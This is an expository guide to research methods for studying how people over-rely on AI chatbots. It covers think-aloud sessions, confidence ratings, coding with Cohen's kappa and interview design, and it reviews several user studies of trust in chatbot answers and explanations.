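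Questions about reasons belong at the end, when answering them can no longer affect the task. Ericsson and Simon argue that an answer is stronger evidence the less the question gives away. If a participant says during the task, "I'd better look up those opening hours", this is strong evidence that they thought of checking. It is weaker evidence if they mention it only when the researcher asks, "Did you check anything, and if so what?" A plain yes to "Did you check the opening hours?" is the weakest, because people can say yes without remembering anything. The researcher should therefore start with open questions about particular moments and ask the more specific ones last.

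Russo and colleagues recommend testing for reactivity by giving the same tasks to a silent group. In a chatbot study, the researcher could compare how many of the chatbot's errors each group accepts. This comparison needs more people than most think-aloud studies have. If 60% of silent participants accepted a particular error, and thinking aloud reduced this to 45%, a researcher would need about 170 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including several errors in each person's tasks would reduce that number, but with a silent group of ten, the researcher could detect only a very large effect.

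### When to ask about confidence

Researchers often want to know how sure participants are of each answer, but asking can also change how participants perform. Double and Birney's review includes experiments in which people did better on reasoning tests when they rated their confidence after each question, and others in which the ratings made no difference. In one experiment, the ratings helped people who were confident in their reasoning and hurt people who were not. Comparing average scores could miss such an effect. *Do Confidence Ratings Reactively Modify Children's Academic Assessment Performance?* reports a three-year study of schoolchildren in which ratings had no such effect.

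The wording may explain part of this inconsistency. Double and Birney (2019), in *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, found that even an irrelevant rating affected people's performance if it contained the word "confident". Rewording the question to avoid "confident" removed the effect. So "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" seems better than "How confident are you?"

Timing matters as well. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, had students judge which of two squares contained more dots:

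| When people gave their confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Never | 79.2% |
| After deciding | 79.8% |
| While deciding, by choosing "definitely left", "maybe left" and so on | 71.3% |

Judging dots is very different from judging a chatbot's reply, but researchers have little reason to risk combining the two questions. They can let people finish with an answer before asking how likely it is to be correct.

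Asking before the chatbot replies has a different drawback, because it makes people commit to a view of their own, much like a cognitive forcing function. But it lets the researcher see how the chatbot changes people's confidence. In an experiment in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves rose more over the course of a task if they had received AI advice. With only a rating at the end, a researcher couldn't tell how much of that confidence people already had at the start.

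If the study is mainly about behavior, the safest choice is to wait until all the tasks are done, then go back through the answers and ask for ratings. People will have forgotten some of what they felt, but being asked can't make them more careful on the next task. If the study is about changes in confidence, the researcher needs ratings before and after, and preferably another group that gives none.

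### Thinking aloud, looking back and writing notes

Speaking during the task leaves the least time for forgetting, but people don't voice everything. Ericsson and Simon point out that practiced actions become automatic and no longer pass through short-term memory. Someone who has pasted chatbot answers into emails every day for a year may do it without any thought they could report. Sun and colleagues cite a study of students writing in English as a foreign language, who voiced the thinking behind only about 8% of their revisions. A participant who accepts an error without comment may have had no doubts, or may have had one too briefly to mention it.

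Retrospective sessions, in which people describe their thoughts afterwards, suit tasks where talking would get in the way, such as writing a difficult letter. Russo and colleagues found that people made fewer statements when they spoke afterwards, with only their own answers in front of them, than when they spoke while solving the same kinds of problem. The number of statements per problem fell from 10.1 to 7.6 for addition and from 17.7 to 4.6 for Raven's matrices, apparently because people had forgotten a lot within moments of finishing.

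When people saw the addition problem again, however, they made 13.3 statements, more than the people who had thought aloud. Russo and colleagues suspect that those who saw the problem again were partly working out what they must have thought. Showing people a chat transcript carries the same risk. If Leila sees the chatbot's claim about the museum again, she may notice that it looks doubtful and sincerely remember doubting it at the time. It helps to do the review straight after the task, to play back what she did on screen as well as the text, and to tell her that "I don't remember" is a good answer.

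Asking people to report their thoughts after a task can also cause reactivity. In the same experiment, this changed accuracy on some tasks, probably because people knew they would have to report.

Participants can write notes during the conversation instead of thinking aloud, which lets hundreds take part at once without a researcher listening. But writing takes more effort than speaking, so people have more opportunity to tidy up their thoughts or leave them out.

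### ThoughtTrace: written thoughts from a thousand users

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of such notes for *ThoughtTrace*. They recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and told them the aim was to "investigate how people interact with AI chatbots". After a tutorial and a short quiz, each person chose two everyday tasks and had ten minutes for each. Participants used one of 20 language models without knowing which. The study produced 2,155 conversations, with 17,058 messages and 10,174 notes.

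Participants could click a button under each of their own messages to write their reasons for sending it, and another under each reply to write their reactions, including "where and why you are satisfied or dissatisfied". The chatbot did not receive these notes. The tutorial told participants to chat as they normally would, but it also told them that the researchers would evaluate the quality of their thoughts. Participants could still add notes after the ten minutes were up, so some notes are closer to retrospective reports. Each note has a timestamp, which should help researchers identify these.

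Most notes are no longer than about 15 words. There are about six notes for every ten messages, and people could attach several to the same message, so at least 40% of messages have none. Since participants chose what to comment on, we can infer very little about what they thought from a missing note.

The notes contain many thoughts that people leave out of their messages. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate how fully people's messages expressed the thoughts in their notes, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22 for reasons but only 2.00 for reactions. They also found 1,000 instances of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations, so a researcher with only the interaction logs would have missed more than half of them.

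Language models had limited success at inferring users' thoughts from chat logs when Jin and colleagues tested three frontier models of the time, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. Another model scored how similar the guesses were to the users' real notes, again from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 means partial overlap. The average was 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions, even though the models could see the user's next message, if there was one, when guessing a reaction. Newer models may do better, but Jin and colleagues point out that several different thoughts can fit the same conversation. A model can't reliably recover a doubt that didn't affect anything the user typed.

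The notes also helped the three models predict users' next messages, raising similarity to the real message from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. This suggests that the notes are related to what people went on to do. But part of the relation could be reactivity, since writing "I wanted a table" may make someone more likely to ask for one.

Jin and colleagues treat the notes as "thoughts-as-reported" rather than "thoughts-as-occurred", because people who know they will have to write down their thoughts may form clearer intentions or more extreme preferences, which are easier to describe. They add that people can't report influences they aren't aware of. The conversations may also have been unusual. They had a median of eight messages, compared with two in WildChat, a large collection of real-world chats, although the ten-minute tasks could account for much of that difference.

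### Satisfied, dissatisfied or deceived?

For research on overreliance, the wording of the reaction prompt is a bigger problem. People who read "where and why you are satisfied or dissatisfied" will tend to review the reply as customers. Jin and colleagues used a language model to sort the reactions into five categories:

| Reaction | Share |
|---|---|
| Explicit affirmation | 72.2% |
| Dissatisfaction with the relevance of the content | 11.9% |
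| Dissatisfaction with the style of presentation | 6.4% |
| Dissatisfaction with the scope | 6.1% |
| Partial satisfaction | 3.4% |

No category covers whether people believed the reply, doubted it or meant to check it. Some notes may still mention this, but the prompt gives people little reason to. If Leila had taken part, she might have reacted to the false opening hours with "Great, just what I needed". That would count as affirmation, as would the same words from someone who had just confirmed a correct answer on the museum's website. We therefore can't use the 72.2% figure to work out how often people relied on the chatbot too much, especially since nobody had an answer key for the tasks.

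The prompt also asks people to say why, which Ericsson and Simon would class as explaining. Someone who has to explain why they are satisfied with a reply may reread it more carefully and notice an error. Asking about satisfaction made sense for Jin and colleagues, who were studying users' needs and preferences, but a study of overreliance needs a different prompt.

The researcher could ask, "What went through your mind as you read this reply?" People could then mention a doubt or a plan to check without being reminded that checking was an option. Many would probably still write only "looks good". After the task, when questions can no longer change the result, the researcher could return to the replies that got this answer and ask what the person had done with the information.

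## Finding overreliance in think-aloud records

A think-aloud session produces a sound recording, a video of the screen and a chat transcript. To find overreliance in them, the researcher has to establish what the chatbot got wrong, whether the participant noticed, and what the participant did next. Records like these have helped researchers identify the features of an answer that people use to decide whether to believe it. Later experiments have found that those features often don't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

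### From recording to codes

The first step is a transcript that combines speech with actions. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, transcribed everything their participants said, then used the videos to add their actions in square brackets. A line might read, "That looks right [opens link, closes it after two seconds]." We would think this person hadn't checked at all if we had only the speech, and we might think they had checked properly if we had only the log of clicks.

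Next, the researcher splits the chatbot's replies into separate claims and marks each as right or wrong. A single reply may give a museum's opening hours, ticket price and nearest bus stop, and the participant may check one of these and accept the others. The researcher should mark the claims before reading the participant's comments on them, because a participant's doubts can make a correct claim look suspicious. Claims that nobody can settle need their own label, and the researcher should leave them out of the overreliance and underreliance rates.

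The researcher then codes each claim, which means labelling what the participant noticed, said and did. Here is an invented coding sheet for Leila's trip to Copenhagen:

| Chatbot's claim | Answer key | What Leila said | What she did | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The museum is open on Mondays | Wrong | "Monday, great" | Copied it into her itinerary | Overreliance |
| A ticket costs 130 kroner | Right | "That seems a lot" | Opened the museum's website, then copied the price | Appropriate reliance |
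| The harbour bus takes cards | Right | "I doubt it" | Planned to bring cash | Underreliance |
| The castle is a ten-minute walk away | Wrong | Nothing | Left the castle out | Unclear |

The last claim is the hardest to code. Leila may have realized that the castle was further away, or she may not like castles. A score based only on her finished itinerary, like the one Liu and colleagues used, would count this as an error avoided. The researcher can ask her about it after all the tasks.

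Codes for how people work are useful alongside codes for single claims. Liu and colleagues found that users with low overreliance tended to read the task carefully at the start and work more independently after verifying a reply, while users with high overreliance kept returning to the chatbot's replies throughout.

Finally, the researcher groups the codes into recurring themes, a method called thematic analysis. Codes often change during this step. Visani Scozzi and colleagues started with one code for checking sources, then split it into checking whether a source exists and checking whether it is reputable. The split is useful because an invented reference fails the first check, while an unreliable blog post passes it but fails the second.

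### Comparing two coders

Two people may well disagree about whether "hmm, okay" expresses doubt, though they will rarely disagree about whether a participant opened a link. To find out how much a code depends on who applies it, a second person codes some of the records without seeing the first person's codes.

Suppose two coders each look at 50 moments when a participant read a wrong claim, and decide whether the participant voiced doubt.

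| | Coder B: doubt | Coder B: no doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: doubt | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Coder A: no doubt | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 11 | 39 | 50 |

They agree on 43 of the 50 moments, or 86%. But since both coders chose "no doubt" most of the time, they would often have agreed even if they had assigned their codes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

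Coder A chose "doubt" 24% of the time and coder B 22%. By chance, both would choose "doubt" in 0.24 × 0.22 ≈ 5% of cases and "no doubt" in 0.76 × 0.78 ≈ 59%, so chance agreement is about 65%.

kappa = (0.86 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common rules of thumb, 0.60 is moderate and above 0.80 is very good. In this example, the coders found similar numbers of moments of doubt (12 and 11) but agreed on only 8. The total is therefore more trustworthy than any conclusion about which participants had doubts. The coders should discuss the seven disagreements, tighten the definition (for instance, "hmm" alone doesn't count) and then code a new set of moments. Even a high kappa wouldn't show that the code is right, because two coders following the same rule can make the same mistake.

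Visani Scozzi and colleagues don't report a kappa. The first author did the coding, and all three authors discussed the codes and refined their definitions. Many qualitative researchers prefer this approach because they see themes as interpretations rather than measurements. It seems reasonable for themes but less so for counts. If one coder finds that six participants accepted errors they had noticed, a second coder might find four or eight.

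### Sixteen people and ChatGPT

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) best shows what this kind of analysis can find. Sixteen people thought aloud on video calls in June 2024 while they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each: one about general knowledge, one about health or law (such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado) and one about mathematics. None knew the answers beforehand. They could send ChatGPT as many messages as they liked and open any links it gave them, but they couldn't search the web themselves. They rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7.

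This produced 48 tasks. ChatGPT gave no answer at first in one of them, and the other 47 came out as follows:

| ChatGPT's first answer | Participant agreed | Participant disagreed | Average confidence when agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 1 | 5.97 |
| Wrong | 9 | 4 | 6.15 |

The overreliance rate was 9/13 (69%), and the underreliance rate was 1/34 (3%). Participants were about as confident when they followed a wrong answer as when they followed a correct one, so a researcher couldn't have used their confidence to find the mistakes.

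The 69% figure is very uncertain, with a 95% range of about 42% to 87% by the Wilson interval, a standard formula for small samples. Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 13 cases are independent. Each person did three tasks, so one trusting participant could account for two or three of the cases, and several participants may have had the same misleading question. If the cases came in pairs from the same person, with a correlation of 0.5 within each pair, they would carry only as much information as about 9 independent cases (13 ÷ 1.5), and the range would widen to about 37% to 90%. Kim and colleagues report these figures only as context and say that the study wasn't designed to produce statistically significant results.

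The category "disagreed" is also ambiguous, because Kim and colleagues compared people's final answers with ChatGPT's first answer, and ChatGPT sometimes changed its answer later in the conversation. Someone who followed the new answer would count as having disagreed with ChatGPT.

Participants then repeated the same tasks with suggested follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 47 repeated tasks, only three final answers changed. All three went from wrong to right, but in two of them ChatGPT had given the correct answer the second time. Confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in 8. Some participants said they felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated its answer, although a chatbot can easily repeat a mistake.

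The recordings were more informative about how people judged the answers. After the first author coded the transcripts and discussed the categories with the others, Kim and colleagues settled on three features that participants said affected their reliance: explanations, inconsistencies and sources.

Explanations here are the supporting details that ChatGPT gives with an answer. One participant called these "very important for having reliability on the answer". Another was so impressed by an explanation that they said, "I would put this on my homework and submit it". The same person rejected ChatGPT's answer in a different task after noticing inconsistencies. In one reply, for example, ChatGPT said that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each city had hosted them twice.

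Sources helped a participant who had to work out how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then looked at the sources and spotted the mistake. Over both rounds, when ChatGPT was wrong and people checked sources, they gave the right answer in seven tasks and followed its wrong answer in four. But people chose when to check, and may have done so mainly when they already had doubts, so those doubts may partly explain the right answers.

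### Testing the same features on 308 people

Kim and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment in August 2024. The 308 participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question they saw a prepared answer from "Theta", a made-up chatbot like the one in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to sources. Participants never found out which answers were right.

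| Agreement with Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta is correct | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta is wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

(Agreement with bare answers was higher when they were wrong because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often whether or not it was right. For wrong answers, agreement rose by about 5 percentage points without sources and about 9 with them. Sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. But when people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, almost as many as when they saw only the answer.

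Participants in the think-aloud study accurately described what they paid attention to. Explanations did affect how much people relied on the chatbot. But the participants also thought that explanations helped them judge whether an answer was reliable, and in general that wasn't true. A language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Kim and colleagues produced the explanations for Theta's wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A think-aloud study can identify a cue that people use, but testing whether the cue helps them requires an experiment that varies the cue independently of whether the answer is right.

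Inconsistencies in the explanations seemed to reduce overreliance. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people still agreed with these 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the consistent ones. However, the contradictions arose by accident and only on particular questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference.

The benefit of sources depends on how people use them, and the think-aloud study probably overstated how often people check them. Its participants checked sources in 64% of the tasks where ChatGPT provided them, but people in the online experiment did so in only 26%, and 189 of the 308 never opened a link. The presence of a researcher may explain part of the gap. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them.

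### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Kim and colleagues used explanations from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Some newer models also produce a reasoning trace, a long text that works through the problem before the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether traces and other explanations help people spot mistakes. The researchers gave high school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, and half the answers were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers.

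| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| An explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

The third column is the overreliance rate. The last column uses a different denominator:

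false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

False trust can fall while overreliance rises. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer (58.0% against 54.2%), but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more correct answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations increase false trust, but in their data false trust was highest when people saw no explanation.

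Presenting arguments for and against the answer gave the lowest overreliance rate. The idea is promising, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a seven-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 57% of the reasoning traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they couldn't have described how R1 reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, nine of the 16 people similarly took ChatGPT's replies as a partly faithful account of how it worked. When a participant says, "Now I see how it got there", the researcher should code this as a belief about the chatbot rather than as a sign of understanding.

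Explanations from a newer model worked much better in one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave people logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, and chose the questions so that 60% of those answers were correct. Each group had 20 people.

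| | Answer only | With ChatGPT-5's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with ChatGPT when it was correct | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Gave the correct answer when ChatGPT was wrong | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Here the explanations helped people use the right answers and reject the wrong ones, but people still failed to correct more than half of ChatGPT's mistakes.

Explanations had no such benefit for visual puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people answer first without help, then with the AI's answer, and then with an explanation as well. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% with the AI's answer and was 49% once the explanation was added. Only the explanation raised people's confidence, from an average of 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

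One plausible reason for the difference is that a logic question contains everything the reader needs to check each step of the explanation. Checking is much harder when the explanation describes a visual pattern, and impossible when it states a fact about Brazil that the reader doesn't know. But the two experiments also used different models, so we can't be sure that the type of task caused the difference.

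In all these experiments, people saw prepared answers and couldn't reply. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, let people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for a given answer. For some participants, it argued for the wrong answer on every question before the last. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, this assistant persuaded them only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for an assistant that had always been right. Without this feedback, it persuaded them 48% of the time, and the assistant that had always been right did no better (38%). Conversations were also more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. Most think-aloud participants get no feedback either, so if they think the chatbot was reliable at the end of a session, that is weak evidence that it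 was.

### When the sources seem to agree

The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who read them could often see that Theta was wrong. Sources may do harm when they seem to support a wrong answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 physicians in dermatology. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an AI's answer with its citations. They judged whether each citation supported the AI's answer and could change their own.

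Overall, the AI raised their accuracy from 71% to 83%. But the risk was in the 48 cases where a physician had been right and the AI was wrong:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept their correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

This doesn't prove that the citations misled the physicians, because the mistakes that sources seem to support are probably also the more plausible ones, and physicians might have accepted many of them without any citations. Still, "the participant checked the source" is too crude a code for a think-aloud record. The researcher should also record what the source says and whether the participant understood it.

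People can prefer a worse answer even without sources. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question. Many participants preferred the lower-quality answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on.

Putting the evidence next to an AI's answer might encourage people to read it, but a think-aloud pretest showed that it can also let them do the task without the AI. For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) planned an experiment in which people would use an AI to judge whether claims in the news were true. In the first three of five think-aloud sessions, people often read the evidence and ignored the AI. The experiment would therefore have revealed little about reliance, and its results might not have exposed the problem. The researchers changed the question to whether people would use the AI's verdict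 or do more research, and added a limit of five minutes per claim. The 208 people in the final experiment still overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether or not they had also seen an explanation.

### Researchers doing their own work

Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed 16 academic researchers using chatbots of their choice for tasks they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarizing an article. The participants knew that the study was about how people look for information with language models, but learned only afterwards that it was about verification. Each person worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then gave a short interview.

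Nine of the 16 said they didn't trust language models but used them anyway because they were useful. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a similar gap between trust and reliance in an experiment with an interface that showed people which claims in a chatbot's answer had evidence behind them. The 26 participants trusted the chatbot less with this interface, but their reliance on its answers didn't change significantly.

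Some participants' decisions about checking seemed to depend on what had just happened. One person had received inaccurate quotations from ChatGPT before, so they looked up a quotation in the original paper. It was accurate, and they didn't check the next two. Six people put off checking until they would need the information for a paper or thesis, but a 30-minute session can't show whether they ever did.

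Six participants noticed errors and accepted the answers anyway. One saw that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" in its summary of a paper about GPT-4V, a version that can process images, and said "it kind of doesn't matter". The mistake made no difference to what this participant wanted to know. If they later copied "GPT-4" into a thesis, they would be acting on a wrong output, which is overreliance. But if they only used the summary to decide whether to read the paper, they don't seem to have done anything wrong.

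The claims that people accepted without comment are even harder to interpret, because Visani Scozzi and colleagues didn't mark every claim as right or wrong. If a participant accepts 40 claims without checking them and the chatbot is right 95% of the time, about two are cases of overreliance. If the chatbot is right only half the time, about 20 are. The recording would look the same in both cases. Without an answer key, researchers can show that people accepted claims without checking them, but they can show overreliance only for particular claims they can establish were wrong.

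When a participant accepts a wrong claim, the researcher has to establish where it came from. One participant was looking for papers with ConsensusGPT, a chatbot that retrieves its results from the research tool Consensus. They opened a link to a paper that Consensus had wrongly labelled a "systematic review", and discarded it because they weren't interested in systematic reviews. The chatbot, which the participant distrusted, had called the paper a "study". The participant lost a paper they might have wanted because they believed Consensus's label, not because they relied on the chatbot. Researchers who let people choose their own tasks could look for overreliance by checking a random sample of the accepted claims after the session. For academic work, they may need help from an expert in the participant's field.

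The counts in this study are probably too low. Visani Scozzi and colleagues acknowledge that they missed most quick decisions not to verify something, because participants mentioned only the decisions they were aware of making.

### Searching for health information

*Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* (Wardle, Urbani and Wang, 2025) reports a larger think-aloud study, but its records contain less of what we need to detect overreliance. Twenty-seven people used Google, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa in 2024 to research a health question of their own and whether the herb St John's wort is effective against depression. Three researchers each developed codes from the transcripts, then combined them into a list of 34 and applied it to all the sessions.

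Of the 27 participants, 15 reported using information from AI tools despite doubting that the tools were trustworthy. But the researchers didn't record people's screens, and they don't describe scoring the answers as right or wrong. They chose St John's wort partly because the science was unsettled, which helps in studying how people deal with conflicting information but makes errors hard to count. Participants also often used the information as a starting point for more searching. One said that they wouldn't simply trust ChatGPT's answer, but that it would be "a really good start". If they did then check it, they were using the chatbot sensibly.

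## Interviewing users about how they rely on chatbots

A think-aloud session usually ends before people have used what the chatbot told them. The participant who called ChatGPT's answer "a really good start" may have checked it later or forgotten about it. An interviewer can ask what happened next, but the answers depend on memory and honesty, so a good interviewer asks about things people can remember and have little reason to embellish.

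### Choosing whom to interview

Researchers studying reliance can learn from interviewing light users as well as heavy users. Some light users rarely use chatbots after a bad experience, and a researcher who talks only to heavy users can't tell which habits come with heavy use. For *It's OK Because*, Kim, Toyama and colleagues (2026) studied how students justify using AI for their writing, and invited only those who used it at least "sometimes". That suited their question, but a study of reliance would benefit from also including students who tried ChatGPT twice and gave up.

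Frequency of use is only a rough guide to reliance, so interviewers can also choose people by their questionnaire scores. Hossain and Nawmi (2026), in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing*, tested a 20-item reliance scale on 382 undergraduates and interviewed 14 students from across the range of scores. They note that the developers of an earlier scale had gathered this kind of evidence only from high scorers.

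Participants also need to feel safe describing what they do. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026) reports interviews with 12 postgraduates whose programme taught them to use AI and allowed it, so they could speak openly. However, students who have to hide their use may have quite different habits.

### Starting with one occasion

*Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students* (Selim, 2024) describes interviews with 23 postgraduates, who answered general questions such as "How does using ChatGPT make you feel?" Eleven talked about dependence and 12 about losing skills. These questions suited a study of feelings but are too broad for a study of reliance, because people who describe their habits in general tend to describe their good ones. The interviewers for *Co-Writing with AI* instead had students recall one recent assignment.

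Having the participant open the actual conversation is better still. In *Relying on LLMs*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 16 computer science students copy recent chats into a document, mark the parts they had used, and comment on what they did with each part and why. The interview questions came after that.

Kim, Toyama and colleagues also went through students' chat logs with them. A few students said that using AI was fine as long as they didn't copy and paste its text, but their essays and logs suggested that they had done so, and two of them hadn't realized it. Only five of the 20 students had shared their final essays, so the researchers could have made this comparison for at most five. Without the logs, an interviewer would probably have recorded that none of these students copied.

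Here is an example of a guide for an interview of about an hour:

| Question | Reason for asking it |
|---|---|
| 1. "What was the last thing you used a chatbot for that mattered to you?" | People remember one occasion better than a habit, and "last" discourages them from choosing a flattering example. |
| 2. "Could you open that conversation and take me through it?" | The text corrects their memory, and the interviewer can see what the chatbot claimed. |
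| 3. "What did you do with this answer?" | The chat doesn't show whether they copied the answer, changed it or ignored it. |
| 4. "What happened between reading it and using it?", then "Which parts did you check, and how?" | The open question comes first, as in the review after a think-aloud session. |
| 5. "Which parts of this did you want to do or decide yourself?" | Only the user knows which decisions they meant to keep. |
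| 6. "When did you last find out that a chatbot had been wrong? What had you already done with the answer?" | The reply shows whether they caught the error before or after acting on it. |
| 7. "How typical was the conversation we looked at?" | They now have a real case to compare their habits with. |
| 8. "Some people worry about overreliance on chatbots. What does that mean to you, and does it fit anything you do?" | The word can sound like an accusation, so it comes after everything it might influence. |

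In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) give rules for an AI interviewer that are useful for follow-up questions. They drew the rules from a guide to good interviewing written by sociologists. The interviewer should let people raise topics themselves, ask about specific events, ask one question at a time and never suggest an answer. If Leila says she always double-checks opening hours, the interviewer can ask how she checked them the last time. Asking "Did you look at the museum's website?" would suggest an answer.

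The "how" in question 4 matters because people can check AI output without being able to judge what they find. In *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026), 91.6% of surveyed students endorsed verifying AI output, but they reported less growth in their ability to evaluate its accuracy. One interviewee who consulted authoritative sources said, "my judgment is not yet that strong".

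When asked about the ethics of using AI, 15 of the 20 students interviewed by Kim, Toyama and colleagues shifted between justifications as they talked, and sometimes contradicted themselves. One argued that AI-written text was ethical if they agreed with it, then said that using AI against a teacher's rules was "definitely unethical, even though I still do it". If an interviewer starts by asking about "overreliance", people may spend the rest of the interview defending themselves.

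### How many interviews are enough?

Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, when further interviews no longer produce new themes. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes how Guest, Bunce and Johnson analysed 60 interviews and reached saturation by the twelfth. Their interviewees were fairly similar and their topic was narrow. Hagaman and Wutich needed 20 to 40 interviews to find themes that cut across several cultures. Francis and colleagues recommend choosing a stopping rule in advance, such as analysing ten interviews and then continuing until three more add nothing new.

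A simple calculation gives a sense of what a small sample can find. Suppose 15% of users paste chatbot answers into work emails without reading them, and a researcher interviews 16 users chosen at random. Each interviewee has an 85% chance of not having the habit, so the chance that at least one of them has it is

1 − 0.85^16 ≈ 1 − 0.07 = 0.93, or 93%.

The chance of hearing about the habit is this high only if everyone who has it mentions it. If half of them don't mention it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.925^16, or about 71%. Detecting an embarrassing habit therefore takes more interviews than detecting an equally common harmless one.

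The 93% also applies to one habit at a time. If ten unrelated habits are each held by 15% of users, the chance of hearing about all ten is 0.93^10, a little under 50%. Raising that to 93% would take about 30 interviews. Rarity makes a much bigger difference. A 93% chance of hearing about a single habit held by 1.5% of users would take about 172 interviews. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, found the same pattern in simulations, where the required sample depended more on how likely each theme was to come up than on the number of themes.

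These interviews don't let a researcher estimate how common a habit is. Selim's figure of 11 out of 23 students is 48%, but even for a random sample the 95% confidence interval would be about 29% to 67%. The students had responded to flyers on one campus, so they weren't a random sample. If a researcher recruits equal numbers of light and heavy users, the percentages mostly reflect that choice. People may also have a habit but not think to mention it.

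Saturation also does not show that the answers are true. After 16 interviews in which everyone says "I always check", a researcher may stop hearing anything new without having looked at any chat logs. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes an alternative called information power, in which the number of interviews needed depends partly on how narrow the question is and how good the interview conversations are. By that standard, ten interviews with chat logs open may be more informative than 20 without them.

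### What 192 users said they check

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked people in the German-speaking countries about hallucinations, meaning plausible but false statements by a language model. Their study, which they call qualitative, used an online survey of mostly open-ended questions instead of interviews. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people filled it in. Five had never used a chatbot and explained why, and the other 187 answered the remaining questions.

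Of these users, 38% said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. People reported checking answers for university essays or work, but not simple facts, general knowledge or things of little personal importance. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions in unfamiliar areas, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and for deciding what to buy.

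This seems a sensible way to divide one's effort. Other people had weaker rules. One checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me", which will miss the most convincing errors. Another hadn't checked any answers because they "thought ChatGPT was reputable".

These are all claims about behavior, and some contradict other answers in the same survey. Ryser and colleagues found people who said they always verified the output but also admitted to relying uncritically on the chatbot's summaries. Those people may have understood "always" to mean "whenever I look something up". An interviewer could have asked them, but a written survey has no follow-up questions. Ryser and colleagues also cite another survey in which only 27% of people in Germany reported verifying AI-generated content. The gap shows that the 38% is weak evidence of what people do, though it doesn't show that anyone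 was lying, because the wording and the samples differed.

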